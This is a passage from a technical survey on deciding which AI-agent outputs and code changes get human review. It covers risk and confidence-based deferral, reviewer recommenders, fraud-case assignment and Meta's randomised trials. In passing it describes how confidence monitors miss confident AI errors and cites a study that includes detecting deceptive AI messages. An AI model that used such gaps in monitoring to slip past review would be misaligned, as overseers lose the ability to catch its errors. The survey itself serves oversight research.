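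The earlier formula ranks reviews by harm prevented per unit of cost, and predicted effort is an estimate of that cost. If two changes are equally risky, reviewers should start with the one that takes less effort. Predictions of effort are therefore better suited to planning reviewers' hours, or to asking an agent to break up a large change before anyone reads it. Dao and colleagues mainly want to spare maintainers low-quality work that takes a lot of effort to review, which is a sensible aim for a volunteer project. They recognise that a size limit could block necessary large changes, and suggest exceptions for pull requests linked to an issue the project already tracks.

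A model can instead predict harm directly, as Meta's risk model does with production incidents. Good training data is harder to get, because serious incidents are rare and a change usually has to get past review before it can cause one. If reviewers always catch a certain kind of dangerous change, the incident records show no harm from it. A model trained on those records may rate that kind of change as safe and let it skip the review that was catching it. Counting serious faults found in review as harm, along with incidents, would reduce this problem.

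### Rules based on consequences

An overseer can also sort changes by what they could damage, without predicting anything from past data. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes such a system for banks and other regulated businesses. What people have to do for each change depends on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the change affects customers, whether the company can undo it, and whether it involves personal data.

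| Kind of change | Kang's example | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Affects a function that a regulator requires people to oversee | Lowering a loan approval threshold | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve the release |
| Affects customers directly, or indirectly with personal data or no way to undo it | Adding a date filter to a mobile banking app | Approve the release |
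| Other internal changes | Making an internal build system retry failed steps | Step in if monitoring finds a problem |

Under these rules, a one-line change to loan approvals gets full review, however routine it looks, and an auditor can see why. But the rules are based only on how much harm a change could do, not how likely it is to be wrong. A bank with more loan-related changes than its experts can read would still need some way to rank them.

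Kang reports no tests of the proposal in use and no data from working companies. A planned survey of five to eight practitioners had not yet taken place. Kang estimates that companies would keep 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents, but this is an average of assumed numbers. The central figure of 91% assumes that 70% of tasks run at 98% of full speed, 20% at 85%, and 10% at 55%.

The rules also contain an error. Kang claims that raising any of the risks never reduces oversight, but an internal change directly connected to a regulated function gets the strictest review, and only the middle level if it also affects customers directly. This happens because the procedure stops at the first rule that applies, and it checks for direct effects on customers before it checks for a connection to a regulated function. Applying every rule and keeping the strictest result would fix this. The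 rules may also require no human approval for an internal change that involves personal data and cannot be undone.

Kang suggests first running the system in "shadow mode", where it classifies changes without affecting who reviews them, so the company can compare the results with people's judgment. That test takes little effort and could expose such errors. Another of Kang's safeguards is weaker than it looks. A kind of task can move to a lower level of oversight after 20 consecutive clean releases, if it also meets other conditions. But even if 14% of releases were faulty, 20 in a row would all be clean about one time in twenty.

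### Sending people the cases where the AI system is unsure

Deferral often relies on a confidence score from the AI system itself. Developers can ask the system how sure it is, read the probability it assigns to its answer, or have it answer many times and count how often the answers agree. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the system is right. For example, about 80% of answers with a score of 80% should be correct.

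In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of deferral at Google DeepMind. They built an AI system that searches the web to check whether a sentence is accurate, and ran it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The system judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence score was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. This score was fairly well calibrated. The system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several paid reviewers.

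The reviewers did better than the AI system on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, getting 71.3% right compared with 60.5%. Using their answers for those sentences and the AI system's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct answers. This took roughly 60 hours of reviewers' time, or two hours per additional correct answer. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

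Most of the AI system's mistakes never reached a person, as these approximate counts show.

| Confidence | Sentences | AI errors | Who decided |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 111 | People |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 125 | AI system |

Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy could not have gone above about 93.5%. Calibration does not solve this, because a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it scores at 95%, and those errors add up when most answers have high scores. Sending people more of the confident answers didn't help either, because these reviewers were less accurate than the AI system on those answers. With a cut-off above about 74%, the people and the AI system together did no better than the AI system alone.

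Reviewers did better when they could see the AI system's search results and the passages it had selected. Their majority vote was then right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. When they also saw the system's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the system was right but worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. In a later round, after more practice, individual reviewers working unaided were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The search results and passages no longer made a measurable difference, and a display that included the system's verdict and confidence made reviewers less accurate. An overseer who sets a cut-off or designs a display around new reviewers should test it again once those reviewers have experience.

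### The same cut-off can flag one output in a hundred or four in ten

A confidence score also depends on how the developer sets up the AI system. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, as a public body might sort documents before analysing them. Yorke tried eight setups, which differed in details like whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. All eight matched the human labels at similar rates, from 68.2% to 70.3%.

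Yorke then applied the same rule to every setup, referring any output that scored below 0.99 to a person. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic at a chosen point in its answer. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the setup.

With the default setup, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, which contained about two thirds of the errors. With a setup that reasoned step by step before answering, nearly every score was close to 1, so the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs and missed almost all the errors. One likely cause is that when reasoning comes first, the program reads the probability before the model has reached its final answer. Yorke therefore warns against concluding that reasoning makes models overconfident. No people reviewed the flagged outputs, so the experiment measured how many cases would reach reviewers but not how many errors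 they would correct.

Agreement between setups was not a safe substitute for the score, because on 191 questions (about 16%) all eight setups gave the same label, which differed from the human one. Some of the human labels may be wrong, since a question can fit more than one topic. But setups of one model probably share mistakes, and these would never reach a person if people reviewed only disagreements, as with the monitors described earlier. Before using any cut-off, an organisation should have people label a few hundred outputs and count the errors above and below it, then repeat the check whenever the prompt or model changes.

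### When people add accuracy

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* is the largest test of how much human and AI errors differ. It compared groups of three paid online reviewers with AI models on 3,957 questions. The tasks included fact-checking, spotting deceptive AI messages and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The reviewers' most common answer was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet's answer was right on 65.3%. The reviewers were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would be right on 78.0%.

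The routing methods in the study captured almost none of this gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and sources of answers. Even when they picked the best method for each combination after seeing the test results, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever of the two sources was more accurate overall. Jain and colleagues tested a single task, with a score that worked well on it, so their success may not carry over to other work.

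Calibrating the models' confidence scores brought them closer to the true error rates overall but did not make errors much easier to find. If an AI system is right 65% of the time and gives every answer a score of 65%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. Deferral depends on wrong answers getting lower scores than right ones. On this measure, Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 and Gemini's had 0.68.

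On robot instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the routing rule favoured the AI system when both sides were unanimous. As a result, the rule overrode 39 correct human refusals across the unsafe robot tasks. For safety decisions like these, a human refusal should probably stop the action however confident the AI system is, even though that would also block some safe instructions.

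Another pattern appeared in questions about cultural knowledge, where Sonnet and the reviewers marked each of several answers true or false. Among the questions on which they disagreed, the reviewers were correct on 96 and Sonnet on 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one answer true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, the reviewers were correct on 20 and Sonnet on 133. A routing rule based on this pattern might work better than one based on confidence, but the pattern may only reflect how the researchers built the question set, since nearly all the questions had exactly one true answer.

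Patterns of this kind from an earlier study did not help with the new questions. The researchers gave a language model a list of the question types on which people had done better in that study, and asked it to route the new questions accordingly. This routing was about one percentage point less accurate than the AI system alone, a difference small enough to be chance. An overseer who finds such a pattern in a team's own records should test it on later outputs before using it to decide what people review.

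## Tests on past data: choosing reviewers by expertise, availability and cost

Suppose two code changes need human review, one to a payment system and one to a user interface. Each review takes an hour, and each reviewer can take only one change. Three people could do the work. The figures that follow for each person's chance of catching an error, cost and wait are invented.

| Reviewer | Chance of catching a payment error | Chance of catching an interface error | Cost per hour | Wait |
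|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 | €120 | Two days |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.8 | €70 | None |
| Chi | 0.3 | 0.6 | €40 | None |

Six assignments are possible. If each change contains one error, the average number of errors caught is the sum of the two reviewers' chances of catching an error. The wait is the time until both reviews can start.

| Payment | Interface | Expected catches | Cost | Wait | Beaten by |
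|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 1.7 | €190 | Two days | |
| Ana | Chi | 1.5 | €160 | Two days | |
| Ben | Ana | 1.4 | €190 | Two days | Ana/Ben |
| Ben | Chi | 1.2 | €110 | None | |
| Chi | Ana | 1.1 | €160 | Two days | Ana/Chi |
| Chi | Ben | 1.1 | €110 | None | Ben/Chi |

The overseer can discard three of these without deciding how much a caught error is worth. Ben/Ana, for example, costs as much and takes as long as Ana/Ben but catches fewer errors. The other three are *non-dominated*, meaning that for each one, no other assignment is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Ana/Ben catches the most errors, Ben/Chi is cheap and immediate, and Ana/Chi lies in between.

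A program that chooses among them by putting a price on each caught error and subtracting the review cost will never choose Ana/Chi, whatever the price. Replacing Chi with Ben costs €30 more and catches 0.2 more errors, which is worthwhile if a catch is worth more than €150. Replacing Ana with Ben saves €50 and catches 0.3 fewer errors, which is worthwhile if a catch is worth less than about €167. Every price meets at least one of these conditions, and charging for the wait only makes Ana less attractive. But Ana/Chi catches the most errors for an overseer who has €170 to spend and can wait two days. This is one reason to find the whole non-dominated set before settling on a single score.

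### How evolutionary search finds the set

Ten changes can be assigned to twenty reviewers in about 670 billion ways if each change gets one reviewer and no reviewer takes more than one change. Most tools that recommend code reviewers handle one change at a time, but they may have to pick a group of reviewers for it. A project with 202 reviewers has about 2.7 billion possible groups of five.

*Evolutionary search* scores only a small fraction of the possibilities and builds new candidates from those that score well. *WhoReview* (Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues, 2021) uses it to pick reviewers for a code change.

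1. Create many random groups of reviewers and score each group on every objective.
2. Cut two groups at a random point and exchange the parts after the cut, removing anyone who now appears twice.
3. Sometimes replace one person in a group with a random colleague, so that the search can reach people the current groups leave out.
4. Keep the groups with the best trade-offs and repeat.

The final groups approximate the non-dominated set, but the search may not have found all of it. The choice of algorithm seems to matter little, because the four that Chouchen and colleagues tried gave similar recommendations. All four did much better than purely random search.

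WhoReview then ranks people by how many of the non-dominated groups they belong to. In the example above, this would not distinguish between Ana, Ben and Chi, because each appears in two of the three non-dominated assignments. Al-Zubaidi, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2020), in *Workload-Aware Reviewer Recommendation using a Multi-objective Search-Based Approach*, instead pick the solution closest to an ideal point. In both cases a program makes the final trade-off. Experiments are needed to test whether an overseer who could see the whole set would do better.

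### What the search tries to improve

*Code Reviewer Recommendations as a Multi-Objective Problem* (2020) presents a method that balances reviewers' expertise, availability and past collaboration. On nine open-source projects, the method made better recommendations on average than earlier ones. According to the paper, a history of working together can make reviews better or worse. WhoReview treats it as a benefit, maximising a combined measure of expertise and collaboration while keeping the chosen reviewers' workload low.

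WhoReview scores a person's expertise on a file by adding up, over that file and others with similar paths,

$$\text{comments}\times\left(1-\frac{\text{days since last comment}}{\text{age of the project in days}}\right).$$

In the paper's example, a candidate in a year-old project made 27 comments on one similar file, the last one eight days ago, and a few on two others. Her score comes to about 37, although the paper gives 173.37. The formula discounts old comments slowly, so in a ten-year-old project, comments from a year ago keep 90% of their weight.

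WhoReview's workload measure is better than counting open reviews. For each open review, it multiplies the number of files by how long reviews of those files usually take, relative to the project's longest review. But it measures that time in calendar days, so a file can look hard to review just because its usual reviewer is slow to start.

Chouchen and colleagues tested the method on the latest 1,000 reviews in each of four open-source projects. Depending on the project, its top suggestion was one of the actual reviewers 58% to 68% of the time, and its top ten suggestions included 68% to 77% of the actual reviewers. The averages across projects are about 62% and 72%. The abstract gives them as 68% and 77%, which are the best results for any project. The older recommender cHRev got its top suggestion right about 48% of the time.

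Al-Zubaidi and colleagues also use two objectives. The first combines past edits, past reviews, how often the person accepts invitations, and familiarity with the author. The second is an even spread of pending reviews, measured with entropy. On four projects, searching with both objectives matched the past reviewers much better than searching with either alone. The gains were generally larger over the search that used only the first objective, so searching on workload alone apparently came closer to the teams' past choices, which would be surprising if the teams had chosen reviewers mainly for expertise.

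### Why agreement with past choices is a weak test

These tests measure how well a program guesses who reviewed a change. That is a good measure of who *should* review it only if the team always picked the best available person, a weakness Chouchen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Ana's team has always sent payment changes to Ben because Ana was busy. The test would give a recommender full marks for naming Ben and none for naming Ana, even though Ana would catch 50% more errors than Ben.

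People the team did not choose as reviewers may have been just as suitable. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh cite a study by Gauthier and colleagues in *Exploring the Notion of Risk in Code Reviewer Recommendation*. In that study, people who were not chosen often said they would have been comfortable doing the review. They might still have missed bugs, but actual reviewers often miss them too, as they did in the Mozilla study.

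High agreement with past reviewer choices can even mean that a recommender is of little use. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* cites interviews in which developers said that recommenders mostly name people they would have thought of anyway. If a team follows such a recommender, next year's records will show the same people reviewing the same files, so its score will rise even if the reviews don't improve.

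Agreement with past reviewer choices still has some value as a sanity check. A recommender that almost never recommends anyone the team has used is either broken or designed to optimize for something else, and someone should find out which.

### Simulating a different choice

*Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover* uses a more informative test. Its researchers went through more than 80,000 past reviews at five large open-source projects, including Rust and Kubernetes. For each review, they replaced one randomly selected reviewer with the recommender's top choice, who then counted as knowing those files in later rounds. They measured three outcomes:

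- Expertise is the share of a change's files that at least one of its reviewers has edited or reviewed before.
- Workload concentration is a Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone does the same number of reviews and near one if a single person does almost all of them.
- Files at risk are those that at most one active developer knows.

Their own recommender, SofiaWL, switches between two rules. If two or fewer people know any file in the change, it looks for someone who would learn from the review and is likely to stay. It scores each candidate by multiplying the share of the files that are new to them by two measures of their activity over the past year. It considers only people who already know at least one of the files.

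For other changes, SofiaWL uses Microsoft's WhoDo, which divides an expertise score by

$$e^{0.5\times\text{open reviews}}.$$

Each additional open review divides a reviewer's score by about 1.65, so an expert with five open reviews needs about twelve times the expertise score of a colleague with none to rank higher.

The table compares SofiaWL with three other methods. *Agreement* is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the first actual reviewer in the recommender's list, so it is 1 if an actual reviewer always comes first. The other columns show changes from what happened in the projects.

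| Method | Who it favours | Agreement | Expertise | Workload concentration | Files at risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| cHRev | People with recent comments on the files | 0.51 | +10.6% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| WhoDo | Experts with few open reviews | 0.22 | +7.4% | −11.3% | +45.9% |
| LearnRec | People who know few of the files | 0.12 | −41.3% | −20.2% | +71.5% |
| SofiaWL | Experts with few open reviews, or committed learners | 0.17 | +3.0% | −12.4% | −27.6% |

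SofiaWL is the only one of the paper's nine methods that improved all three outcomes, although it looks like one of the worst on agreement. None of the nine dominates any other, so a team has to decide which outcome it most needs to improve.

The improvement in workload depends heavily on one setting. SofiaWL looks for learners when two or fewer people know a file, and with that threshold workload concentration fell by 12.4%. It fell by only 3.2% with a threshold of one and 2.3% with a threshold of three. The researchers attribute the better result at two to more frequent use of WhoDo, but SofiaWL would use WhoDo even more often with a threshold of one. A team that adopts the method should not count on a 12% reduction.

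### Sending experts to risky changes

Kazemi and colleagues also consider the risk that a change will introduce a bug. They train a model on past changes to estimate this risk from features such as the change's size and its author's experience. If the risk is above a threshold, cHRev picks an expert. Otherwise, Sofia picks the reviewer. Sofia is an earlier version of SofiaWL that ignores workload.

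In simulations on three of the same projects, this raised expertise by 12.5% and cut files at risk by 19.4%, while the core team's workload rose by only 0.9%. A measure called the *changeset safety ratio* rose by 80%. For each change, the measure multiplies

$$(1-\text{risk})\times(\text{expertise score of the most expert reviewer}),$$

and adds up the results.

The 80% figure is poor evidence of safety. Swapping reviewers in the simulation cannot change which bugs occurred, so the ratio rises only when the reviewers' expertise scores rise. cHRev picks reviewers by that same score, and by itself it raised the ratio by 75% to 104%, depending on the project.

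The formula also gives a higher score to the wrong assignment. Suppose one change has a 90% risk and another has 10%, and the reviewers are an expert with a score of 3 and a novice with a score of 1. Giving the expert the risky change and the novice the safe one yields a "safety" of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Swapping them yields 2.8. Multiplying by the risk, instead of by one minus the risk, would correct this.

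Matching experts to risky changes makes sense because their higher catch rate helps most where errors are likely, but it requires a usable estimate of risk. On Kubernetes, the risk model had 97.5% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on changes that led to later fixes and on those that did not). On Rust, it had 50%, which is no better than guessing.

None of these code recommenders includes a reviewer's hourly rate. They measure cost as workload, so Ana at €120 an hour and Chi at €40 would have the same cost if they had the same number of open reviews. They also measure expertise by contact with files, and none of the tests shows that the recommended reviewers would catch more errors.

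### Records of reviews of AI-written code

These recommenders predate most AI-written code, and tests of them on such code are hard to find. The review records they rely on are also sparser for such code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 39% had a recorded review, and only 16% had one involving a person. Maintainers may have read others without commenting, but recommenders can't use reading that wasn't recorded.

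Even a recorded comment may not be a review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which people often steered or supervised the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. If a developer leaves a comment telling an agent to rerun the tests, cHRev would count it towards that developer's expertise on the file. Comment counts on agent-written files can therefore mislead in the same way as edit history.

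An overseer could keep a better record by noting the faults each reviewer finds, including known faults planted in their normal work. That record would take time to build, but it would measure what the recommender is supposed to predict.

### Dividing fraud cases among a team

Banks often have a record of this kind for fraud detection, because they may later find out whether an analyst's decision was right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to decide who should handle each case. Most of its authors work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. Their method, DeCCaF, works in three steps.

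1. Train a model to estimate the chance that a case is fraudulent. This also gives the chance that an automatic decision would be right.
2. Train another model to estimate the chance that a particular analyst would be right about a particular case. One model covers the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from errors that analysts share. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case.
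3. For each batch of cases, such as a day's work, find the assignment with the most expected correct decisions that keeps everyone within their limit.

If *P*ᵢⱼ is the estimated chance that decision-maker *j* is right about case *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* gets the case and 0 otherwise, the last step is to

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}A_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i A_{ij}=H_j\ \text{for each analyst},\quad \sum_j A_{ij}=1\ \text{for each case}.$$

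*H*ⱼ is the number of cases that analyst *j* takes from the batch. An overseer can change these numbers every day, for example when someone is on holiday, without retraining the models. Missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, so Alves and colleagues give costly cases more weight when they train both models.

Planning the whole batch avoids a mistake easily made when assigning cases one at a time. Ana and Ben are equally good at reviewing the interface change, so if it arrives first, a simple program might assign it to Ana. The payment change then goes to Ben, and the expected number of catches is 1.4 instead of 1.7.

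### How DeCCaF performed

Alves and colleagues used a public dataset of one million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among nine simulated analysts and a second model. Formulas set each analyst's chance of error based on the application's features and the first model's score.

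The tests compared DeCCaF with using only the second model, with random assignment, and with the earlier One-vs-All method. One-vs-All trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each case to the analyst with the highest estimate among those who still have room. The table shows the cost of errors per 100 cases, with a missed fraud counting as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud, in false alarms | Model only | Random | One-vs-All | DeCCaF |
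|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row. Alves and colleagues report a mean cost reduction of 8.4%, which is close to DeCCaF's average lead over One-vs-All. It was significantly better than One-vs-All in five of the six settings. In the top row, it did no better than random assignment. Where a missed fraud counted as much as 88 false alarms, neither method could predict which analysts were likely to be right, so any gain there probably came from choosing suitable cases for the model.

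DeCCaF differs from One-vs-All both in modeling the analysts together and in planning the whole batch, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. Alves and colleagues credit the shared model, but the planning could account for some or all of the gain. Running One-vs-All's estimates through DeCCaF's planning step would separate the two effects.

The test also provides little evidence about how many analysts are worth paying. Alves and colleagues gave the automatic model only about a tenth of the cases, the same share as each analyst, to focus the test on dividing work among people. The costs in the table include errors but not salaries.

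Real analysts would probably be harder to predict than the simulated ones, who never tire, learn or change their habits. Real records also have gaps. If a bank rejects an application, it may never find out whether the applicant was honest, so it cannot count that decision as right or wrong.

Code review has much less data of this kind. DeCCaF's models learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst. At the five projects in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover*, reviewers at the 95th percentile took part in 25 to 51 reviews a month, so they would need five to ten years to do that many. The median reviewer, with two to four a month, would need at least sixty years. DeCCaF performed worse with less training data, so a small software team would do better to estimate expertise for a few broad kinds of change, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Chi, and revise the estimates by hand.

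### Learning who is good at what while assigning work

DeCCaF learns from a fixed set of past decisions. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) study how to keep learning as work arrives when each person or AI model should get a set share of it. They prove that the best rule has a simple form. Each decision-maker *a* has a price λₐ, and each task *x* goes to whoever has the highest value of

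$$\mu_a(x)-\lambda_a,$$

where μₐ(*x*) is the chance that *a* gets the task right. The price represents what it costs the team to use up some of that person's capacity.

Suppose Ana's price is 0.25, Ben's is 0.10 and Chi's is zero. After subtracting these prices, their values for the payment change are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30, so it goes to Ana. For the interface change, they are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.60, so it goes to Ben. Ana is at least as good as the others at both changes, but she gets the payment change because her lead is larger there.

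The program adjusts the penalty for assigning work to each person, raising it when they get more than their share and lowering it when they get less, so nobody has to set the penalties in advance. It also updates its estimates of accuracy after each result. Wu and colleagues report consistent gains over random assignment in tests with language models, other AI models and human labellers. Random assignment is an easy baseline to beat, though, because a sensible manager would already send payment-code changes to payment experts.

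How much a team gains from matching work to reviewers depends on how much the reviewers' strengths differ. If two reviewers share the work equally and each is 20 percentage points more accurate on a different half of it, perfect matching is 10 points more accurate than random assignment. If one reviewer is better by the same margin on everything, matching doesn't help, and the team can only decide how much work to give that person.

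Wu and colleagues limit each reviewer's share of the work only over the long run, so their method can still send Ana five urgent changes on one morning. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for congestion by making the penalty for passing a case to an expert depend on how busy the experts are. Its system learns from feedback that arrives late and only on some cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the pool of experts to change and their reliability to drift. Both settings are closer to conditions in a working team, where people go on leave and a bug may take months to appear.

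### What happens when the best expert gets everything

Without a limit on workload, a method that maximises accuracy will send every case to one expert if that expert is best at all of them. Teams already tend to concentrate reviews on a few people without a program. At the five open-source projects, the busiest fifth of reviewers did between 75% and 84% of the reviews. Their share on Rust was 84%, which in the simulations rose to 88% with a recommender that favoured past reviewers and fell to 59% with WhoDo and 68% with SofiaWL.

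The overload first causes delays, and Ana's queue is already two days long. It affects everyone else more slowly. When researchers at the five projects counted only authors as knowing a file, about 80% of files had at most one active developer who knew them. Counting reviewers too reduced that to 33%. That figure is optimistic, because a quick look at a file hardly makes someone an expert, but reviewing clearly exposes people to code they did not write. If Ana reviews every payment change, Ben and Chi lose that exposure, and the team will have a serious problem when she leaves.

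LearnRec, which favours reviewers who know few of the files, cut expertise by 41% and increased the number of files at risk by 72%, because many of the people it picked soon left the project. Choosing learners who were likely to stay reduced the number of files at risk by about 30%, but still cut expertise by 24%. SofiaWL avoids most of that loss of expertise by using learners only where too few people know the code.

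An overseer can estimate how many errors a team will miss while it trains a reviewer. Suppose Ben reviews twenty payment changes instead of Ana, and each contains one error. The team catches six fewer errors. If the practice raises Ben's catch rate from 0.6 to 0.75 and Ana then leaves, he makes up the loss over the next forty such changes by catching six more errors than he would have without practice. These numbers are invented, and the recommender tests don't measure how much a reviewer improves with practice. Training does less harm on changes where errors are rare or easy to reverse. On dangerous changes, Ben can review alongside Ana, which costs another €70 an hour, but the team still catches every error she would have caught.

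Zhang and colleagues' method of planning around fatigue lets an overseer set both a minimum and a maximum workload for people. Setting a minimum for each kind of change would be a simple way to keep Ben and Chi in practice.

Matching experts to hard cases can also make the best people look bad. Suppose one analyst is right on 80% of hard cases and 95% of easy ones, and a colleague is right on 60% and 90%. The stronger analyst's lead is larger on the hard cases, so a good assignment gives her all of those and leaves the easy ones to her colleague. She is then right on 80% of her cases, and her colleague on 90%. Alves and colleagues warn that this could distort performance reviews, and suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. Those cases would also show when someone has improved. If Chi never gets a payment change, the system will keep its estimate of 0.3 however much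 Chi has learned.

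## Live experiments: changing who is asked to review

A replay of past data assumes that whoever the program names does the review. In a working team, the author may ignore the suggestion, and the person asked may be busy, decline, or approve the change without reading it. A *randomised trial* takes this into account. The company randomly assigns some changes or authors to a new method and keeps the old one for the rest. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in how long reviews take is probably due to the method.

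*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports three such trials, which Meta ran between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Before each trial, the researchers chose measures they hoped to improve and *guardrail measures* they did not want to worsen. *Time in review* is how long a diff waits for reviewers or is under review, excluding the time its author spends revising it. *Viewing time* is how long reviewers spend on the diff's page. It was a guardrail in all three trials because it would fall if reviewers started approving diffs without reading them (Meta, 2022). However, none of the trials counted faults, and a reviewer can look at a diff for ten minutes and still miss one.

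### A more accurate recommender

Meta's old recommender relied on who had edited the code before and often suggested people who had since moved to other projects. In spring 2022, the researchers randomly split 82,000 diffs between the old recommender and a new one. In both groups, authors saw the same kind of list and could click a name or type a different one.

With the new recommender, at least one of the top three people on the list reviewed the diff 73% of the time, up from 59%. The slowest tenth of lists took at least 0.3 seconds to appear, down from at least 4.4 seconds. Authors clicked on a suggestion for 27% more diffs, partly because the new recommender produced a list for more of them. Among diffs with a list, the share where the author clicked on a suggestion rose from 16.8% to 19.6%.

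Reviews did not become detectably faster, and viewing time did not detectably change. Authors clicked on a suggested reviewer only about one time in five, so a better list could affect only a minority of reviews. The new recommender was also better at predicting who would respond than at finding experts. About two thirds of its predictive power came from how long a candidate had spent on the author's earlier diffs and how many reviews the candidate had been assigned, while past edits to the same files contributed 5%. Meta reports a 1.5% increase in diffs reviewed within 24 hours, a small gain compared with the improvement in accuracy.

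### Sending reviews to less busy people

The second trial, in winter 2023, randomly divided 28,000 authors between this recommender and a version that allowed for workload. The new version divided each candidate's score by

$$e^{0.1\times\text{workload}},$$

where workload was the time the person had spent viewing diffs in the past seven days. Microsoft's WhoDo uses the same form with a stronger penalty. Meta's engineers worried about recommending idle people who did not know the code, so the program only reordered the five names already on the list, and the author still chose.

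The researchers had first replayed 1.2 million past reviews to predict the effects.

| Change with the workload-aware version | Replay | Live trial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workload, top suggestion | −73% | −18% |
| Workload, top three suggestions | −41% | −3% (could be chance) |
| Accuracy of top suggestion | −21 points | −5 points |
| Accuracy of top three suggestions | −21 points | −5 points |

The replay was wrong because it could not account for authors overriding the program's suggestions. In the live trial, when the first name on the list was someone with time to spare but little relevant experience, authors picked someone further down. They chose the first name for 20% of diffs instead of 30%. Total clicks, time in review and viewing time did not change detectably. Meta adopted the new version anyway, because it moved some work away from busy people without slowing reviews.

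This is weak evidence against balancing workloads, because the precautions that kept Meta's trial safe also limited how much work the program could move. The paper cites a Microsoft study in which WhoDo shortened reviews by 14% to 21%, depending on the project. It also cites an Ericsson study in which a workload-aware recommender did reasonably well on past data. But when the Ericsson researchers checked 47 changes by hand, they found no reduction in delay or workload, and they decided not to introduce the recommender.

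### Naming one person when a whole team has been asked

Authors at Meta can send a diff to a whole team, for example when they do not know which member should review it. This can lead to the *bystander problem*, in which everyone leaves a shared task to someone else.

Asking more people can be slower, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a request goes to a team of eight. If each member independently has a 30% chance of taking it that day, someone will do so 94% of the time. But if each expects a colleague to take it, and each member's chance falls to 5%, someone will take it only 34% of the time. Asking one named person with a 50% chance of responding would then be better than asking the whole team.

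In spring 2023, Meta's researchers ran a randomised trial with 12,500 authors. When an author in the treatment group sent a diff only to a team, the program also assigned it to one person, picked at random from the top three recommendations. Time in review fell by 11.6%, with no detectable change in viewing time. Meta then made this standard for all diffs sent only to a team. Of the three trials, this one tested the simplest change and was the only one in which reviews became clearly faster.

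Everyone the program named was also a recommended reviewer, so the speed-up may come from naming a person, from choosing a suitable one, or from both. A third group, in which the program named any available team member, would have separated the two effects. Because the choice among three recommended reviewers was random, the researchers could also have tested the value of a better match by comparing diffs that went to the first recommendation with diffs that went to the third, but they report no such comparison.

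One engineer objected that assigned reviews would take time away from other diffs. The researchers looked at diffs that already had a named reviewer and found no detectable slowdown. Such a shift in time would also make the trial overstate the benefit, because the same reviewers serve both groups. Suppose a reviewer has one diff from each group and would normally finish each in ten hours. If being named on one makes her finish it in eight hours and the other in twelve, the trial would show a one-third reduction, although the average wait is still ten hours.

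Meta describes tools for limiting this problem by randomising whole clusters of users, so that people who review each other's code are mostly in the same group. The three trials randomised individual diffs or authors, so part of the 11.6% could be review time taken from the control group's changes.

### Reminding the person who is holding up a change

A team can also remind a specific person after a change has stalled. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 147 code repositories at Microsoft over nine months. A program estimated how long each pull request should take and randomly assigned overdue ones to one of three groups. The first group got no reminder, and the second got a basic one. In the third, the reminder addressed by name the author or reviewer whom the program identified as holding up the change, and it was sent only if there had been no recent activity.

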